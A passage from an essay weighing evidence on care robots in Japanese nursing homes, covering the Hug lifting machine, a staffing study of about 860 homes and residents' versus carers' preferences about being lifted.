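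The same group had earlier counted about 2.4 times as many spoken exchanges during a transfer with Hug as during a lift by hand. This seems to contradict Wright, who saw the machine displace conversation, but if a transfer with Hug takes more than twice as long, people may be talking no more per minute than during a lift by hand. The count also doesn't distinguish instructions such as "hold the handles" from jokes. Still, the result shows that carers who know the machine well can keep talking while they use it.

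Practice wouldn't have solved all of Sakura's problems. Carers at the home where staff had practised said that one Hug could serve only three or four people in the busy hours of the morning or after lunch. Sakura would have needed about a dozen machines for 50 residents, and a single machine could already block its corridors. Hug also can't lift anyone who is unable to sit up.

### Robots in 860 homes

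*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) examines care robots of every kind across Japan, using a 2017 survey of about 860 nursing homes. The method and results are summarised in *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford research centre where Eggleston works.

A simple comparison of homes with and without robots would have been misleading, because a well-run home might both keep its staff and have money for robots. The researchers therefore made use of government subsidies. From 2015, Japan's central government gave prefectures funds to help homes buy care robots, and the prefectures offered different amounts at different times. If the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots they paid for, then

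effect of robots = difference in staffing / difference in the share of homes with robots

where both differences are between generous prefectures and the rest. Suppose that 30 per cent of homes had robots in generous prefectures and 20 per cent elsewhere, and that homes in the generous prefectures had 2.6 per cent more staff on average. Dividing 2.6 by 0.1 gives an effect of 26 per cent for a home that adopts robots.

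Those inputs are invented, but 26 per cent is roughly the increase in total employment that the researchers found. Homes that adopted robots had 28 per cent more care workers and 39 per cent more nurses, and they had less trouble keeping staff. All of the employment growth was in non-regular staff, whose contracts are flexible and often part-time.

The division could also make the result misleading, because it magnifies any other difference between the prefectures, tenfold in the invented example. If a prefecture that subsidised robots also did a little more to help homes recruit, the effect of that help would be counted as an effect of the robots. The results have also changed between versions. A Stanford HAI announcement of a talk by Eggleston and Lee described what seems to be an earlier analysis with the same method, in which robots had little effect on overall staffing and increased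 turnover among regular care workers. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), however, found higher employment and lower monthly wages for regular nurses. The direction of the employment result therefore deserves more confidence than its size.

Most of the evidence on the quality of care comes from a companion study by the same group, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. It reports that homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying or sitting too long in one position. Carers in these homes also shifted effort towards tasks that need a human touch.

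### How both findings can hold

Wright watched carers use one lifting machine, while the economists counted many kinds of device. Lee and colleagues found the strongest link with employment for monitoring robots, such as sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. A bed sensor doesn't come between a carer's hands and a resident, and like the vacuum cleaners, it takes over a task that few carers would miss.

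The homes also differed in how they got their robots. Sakura borrowed them for a short trial, while many homes in the survey had chosen to buy theirs. But even homes that buy robots may not keep using them. Wright interviewed managers and staff at several homes that had bought care robots, and found that people had largely stopped using them within a few months.

The two accounts also agree more than their titles suggest. A home that employs a quarter more people has not saved labour, and Wright argued in 2019 that robots add to carers' tasks while making some of the work less skilled. According to Engineers Ireland, homes with robots wanted more part-time, less experienced workers and fewer experienced ones, which fits his argument. In a country short of carers, extra staff are still good for residents, whatever the reason for hiring them, but a staffing survey doesn't measure whether residents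 felt they were being handled like luggage.

### Whose expectations count?

Among Sakura's carers, lifting by hand was a norm by Bicchieri's test, because they expected it of one another and saw the alternative as disrespectful. The norm is different in Britain, where safety authorities treat hoists as necessary equipment in care homes and a carer who lifted residents by hand all day would probably get disapproving looks. In Japan, only about 15 per cent of homes had a mobile or ceiling hoist in 2014, and only a fifth of those used it daily.

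Residents may not share the carers' norm. Some who tried Hug at Sakura had no complaint, yet the staff rejected it partly on residents' behalf. Hundt, a roboticist, agrees with much of Wright's argument but criticises the book for describing how residents behaved without examining their perspective. The main example is Ito, a woman with dementia who loved animals and became attached to Paro. She wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she talked to people less. Some carers thought Paro was good for her, while others worried that she was retreating into her own world.

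Hundt suggests that Ito may have needed the retreat. A noisy common room can overwhelm people with dementia, and needing to put Paro, the robot seal, to bed gives someone a polite reason to leave. If so, carers who took Paro away and encouraged her to socialise were enforcing their own idea of good company. Hundt is speculating about a woman known only from the book, and says the explanation may not apply to her. The criticism still stands because the carers were also guessing at what her behaviour meant.

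The favourable study of Hug has the same weakness. The researchers say the machine is good for residents in particular, but they gave their questionnaire only to carers. They did ask residents to agree before using Hug on them, and two of the twelve they approached didn't take part. When a resident couldn't sign the consent form, a carer or relative signed it.

Relatives also have expectations about care. Danely interviewed people in Japan who look after older family members, and found that they talked most about touch and physical closeness. But they were describing giving care, and the people they cared for might have described receiving it differently. Many of Sakura's staff had looked after a relative or had wanted to, which may be one reason they felt so strongly about using their hands.

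The resident seems to have the best claim to decide how they are lifted. Carers have a claim too, because a resident who insists on being lifted by hand is asking them to risk hurting their backs. A home could respect both claims by offering the robot before each lift and accepting a refusal when a carer can lift the resident safely. If a resident can't answer clearly, relatives may know what the resident used to like, and carers may know how the resident has been that week. A robot that learned only from the staff's choices at Sakura would treat evidence that carers prefer lifting by hand as evidence that residents prefer it.

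### Mannequins and people

Newer robots are meant to do more of the lift themselves. In Asia Times (2026), Giulia De Togni, who studies care robots at the University of Edinburgh, describes a humanoid slowly lifting a mannequin from a bed in a Tokyo laboratory. The engineers had repeated the test hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. At many of the demonstrations De Togni saw, staff had cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting, and in some cases a person remotely controlled some or all of the robot's movements.

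Practising on a mannequin is sensible because nobody gets hurt if the robot drops it. But a mannequin doesn't stiffen, grab the bed rail or change its mind halfway up, as a person might. Lifting one successfully is therefore evidence of strength and balance, but almost no evidence that the robot can recognise when someone is ready to be lifted.

AIREC, a humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, is the best-known robot of this type. Envisioning's *Elderly Care Robotics*, a technology guide, says AIREC demonstrates changing a diaper and helping to prevent bedsores. The guide doesn't say whether the demonstrations involved patients, volunteers or dummies, and it gives no success rates. Both tasks involve turning someone over in bed, and changing a diaper is also among the most private kinds of care. A convincing trial would have to report how often people asked the robot to stop and whether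 it stopped.

So far, the evidence from real residents is about simpler machines such as Hug, which a carer operates throughout. The feeding robots have also fed real people, but a person can turn away from a fork more easily than from a machine that is holding them up.

Hug took over lifting, the most strenuous of a carer's physical skills, but carers had to learn to position it. It didn't learn from demonstrations, preferences or instructions, so carers still had to remember unstated facts, such as which resident had a sore shoulder, and rely on their shared sense of what was respectful. The carers at Sakura judged that the machine itself was not respectful. Any agreement during a lift was still entirely between the carer and the resident. They apparently managed this well with the machine in the practised home, but staff at Sakura preferred to hold residents in their arms as they lifted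 them.
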